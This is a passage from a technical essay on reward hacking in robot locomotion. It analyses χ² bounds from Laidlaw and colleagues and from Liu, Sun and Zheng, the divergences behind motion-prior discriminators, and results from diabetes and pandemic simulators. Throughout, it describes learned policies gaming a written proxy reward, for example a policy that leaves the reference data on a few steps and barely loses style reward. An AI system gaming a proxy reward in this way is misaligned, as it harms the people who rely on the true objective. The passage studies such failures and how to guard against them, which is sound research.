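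A guarantee of −1.20 therefore means that the policy has moved far enough from the reference for harm to be possible, not that harm is expected. The policy that always limps makes only movements that are in the data, so keeping a policy within the recordings isn't enough to prevent a loss in true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound:

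gain in R ≥ r × gain in P − √((1 − r²) × (χ² − (gain in P)²))

For the two cases above, this bound gives 1.00 and −0.94, exactly what the mixed and limping policies achieve. It is tighter because a gain of 2 in P requires a χ² of at least 4, so only the excess over 4 can lower the true reward. Both bounds guarantee a rise in the true reward under the same condition, that the gain in P is larger than √((1 − r²) × χ²). In this example, the condition holds up to a χ² of 5.33, which corresponds to a policy that uses about 16% of the reference.

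### Closeness in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the written reward. In one test, they used a simulator of diabetes patients and a written reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of health. The reference controller's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the written reward alone lowered it to −599.0, while adding the penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

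In a pandemic simulator, the penalty also prevented the collapse, but the policy scored only slightly better than the reference (−11.17 versus −12.26). A policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The results with the penalty are somewhat optimistic because each uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way.

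The experiments also show that it matters how closeness is measured. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in the policy's actions instead, the diabetes policy scored −74.8, no better than the reference. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action differences alone can guarantee an improvement. Motion priors compare a robot's resulting movements rather than its motor commands, so in this respect they are consistent with the theory.

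### A divergence that stays finite

The bound also requires that the policy never enter a state absent from the reference. In such a state d is 0 and q is not, so χ² is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation does not restrict the true reward there, so the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

Escontrela and colleagues write that the robot dog's discriminator objective minimises the χ² divergence between the data and the policy's movements. If this were the χ² in the bound, the theorem would come close to covering motion priors. They cite Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, a paper on training one network to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. But Mao and colleagues' proof concerns a different divergence, which compares an equal mixture of data and generated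 images with the generated images alone. In the notation used here, with the policy's movements in place of the images, it is

sum over states of (q − d)² / (q + d)

Where d is 0, this term equals q, so the total cannot exceed 2, even for a policy that has nothing in common with the data.

The style reward doesn't quite minimise this divergence either. The proof requires the generating network to aim for a score halfway between the discriminator's two targets, which would be 0 for targets of +1 and −1. The style reward is highest at +1. Mao and colleagues also tried aiming for the "real" target and saw similar results on images, but their proof doesn't cover that version. An extended paper, *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), keeps the same conditions. With an ideal discriminator, the average style reward works out as

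1 − sum over states of q × [q / (d + q)]²

This is also highest when the policy matches the data, and it also has a lower limit of 0. The table compares the three measures.

| Policy | χ² in the bound | Least-squares divergence | Average style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Uses only a fifth of the data | 4 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| Uses only a tenth of the data | 9 | 1.64 | 0.17 |
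| Matches the data for 99% of steps, leaves it for 1% | infinite | 0.01 | 0.745 |
| Never resembles the data | infinite | 2 | 0 |

The robot dog takes 30 control steps a second, so 1% of steps is about one every three seconds, often enough for a regular hard impact. The theorem doesn't protect against such a policy, which loses almost no style reward, far less than a policy that keeps only the best tenth of the recordings. These figures won't hold exactly for a real discriminator, because the gradient penalty smooths its scores, but the style reward still can't fall below a fixed minimum.

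This limit makes training more stable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same divergence, up to a constant factor, for imitation learning. It explains that a divergence with no upper limit produces a learned reward with no upper limit, which makes training unstable. The derivation of IQ-Learn, an earlier algorithm, used the unlimited version, but the algorithm worked much better on continuous control tasks with a version based on the mixture of expert and policy.

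Laidlaw and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They cap the penalty for any single state because it sometimes grew large enough to cause numerical problems. When they estimate χ², they also discard the highest and lowest 1% of values, which could remove most of the stray steps in the example above. These changes make training work, but the algorithm loses part of the guarantee from the theorem it was designed around.

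### Features, weights and impossible references

Even if the discriminator measured the right divergence, it would do so only on the features the designer selects, and those selected for the robot dog leave out torques. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their bound also holds when χ² is computed over states alone, but only if neither the true reward nor the proxy depends on actions. If the true reward includes protecting the robot's motors, it does depend on actions.

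The style term is also only one weighted part of the reward, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it. A designer could instead require a minimum average style reward, but a minimum of 0.74 would still allow the policy that leaves the data for 1% of its steps. The theorem gives a formula for the weight on its own penalty, √(1 − r²) for standardised rewards. This weight is 0.87 when r is 0.5 and 0.44 when r is 0.9, but the designer must know r to calculate it.

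Retargeting can also make the bound uninformative. If the robot's feet are below the floor throughout the retargeted motion, a real robot can't enter any of the reference states. χ² is then infinite for every policy that works, so the bound is the same for a good walk and a vibrating one. References recorded from simulated robots, such as the terrain experts' movements used to train the Kuavo humanoid, avoid this problem if the simulation is accurate.

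A milder form of the problem affects all motion data. No robot will ever repeat a recorded movement exactly, so χ² measured against the recorded clips alone would be infinite for every policy. To apply the theorem, we have to treat the clips as samples from a smooth distribution of movements and choose how far it extends around each clip. With a discriminator, the gradient penalty and the scaling of the inputs set this distance implicitly.

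### When the reference supports the reward

According to the theory, staying close to the motion data limits the harm from a wrong reward if that reward is informative on the data. With a gain of 2 in P and an r of 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to rise if the policy uses at least about 5% of the reference. With an r of 0.1, the policy must use almost 20%, which is about the most it can use and still achieve a gain of 2.

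None of the locomotion experiments discussed here reports r. It could be low even for good recordings. If every clip shows a sound walk, the true reward hardly varies across the data, and its correlation with a velocity reward depends on small differences. The robot dog's clips also didn't cover the speeds the team tested, so they give little evidence of whether the velocity reward ranks gaits sensibly at those speeds. A team could estimate r by asking people to rate a sample of clips and comparing the ratings with the written reward. Liu and colleagues instead treat r as a setting, which adds another choice to make by hand.

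A guarantee against harm also doesn't ensure improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but the bound is not above zero for any policy. The safe course is then to copy the reference, which is a good result if the reference is good. They also show that a policy with a positive guarantee over a nearly optimal reference is itself nearly optimal. With a poor reference, such as the motion of a lame dog, the policy may improve on it and still limp.

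The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose someone deletes the limping clips from the invented recordings and leaves the reward formula alone. Every remaining movement at the right speed is a sound stride, so r rises from 0.5 to 1, and any gain in the written reward is now an equal gain in the true one, measured in standard deviations. The policy that always limps, which previously had a χ² of 9, now lies entirely outside the reference. The guarantee improved because someone watched the clips, recognised the limp and decided the robot shouldn't learn it.
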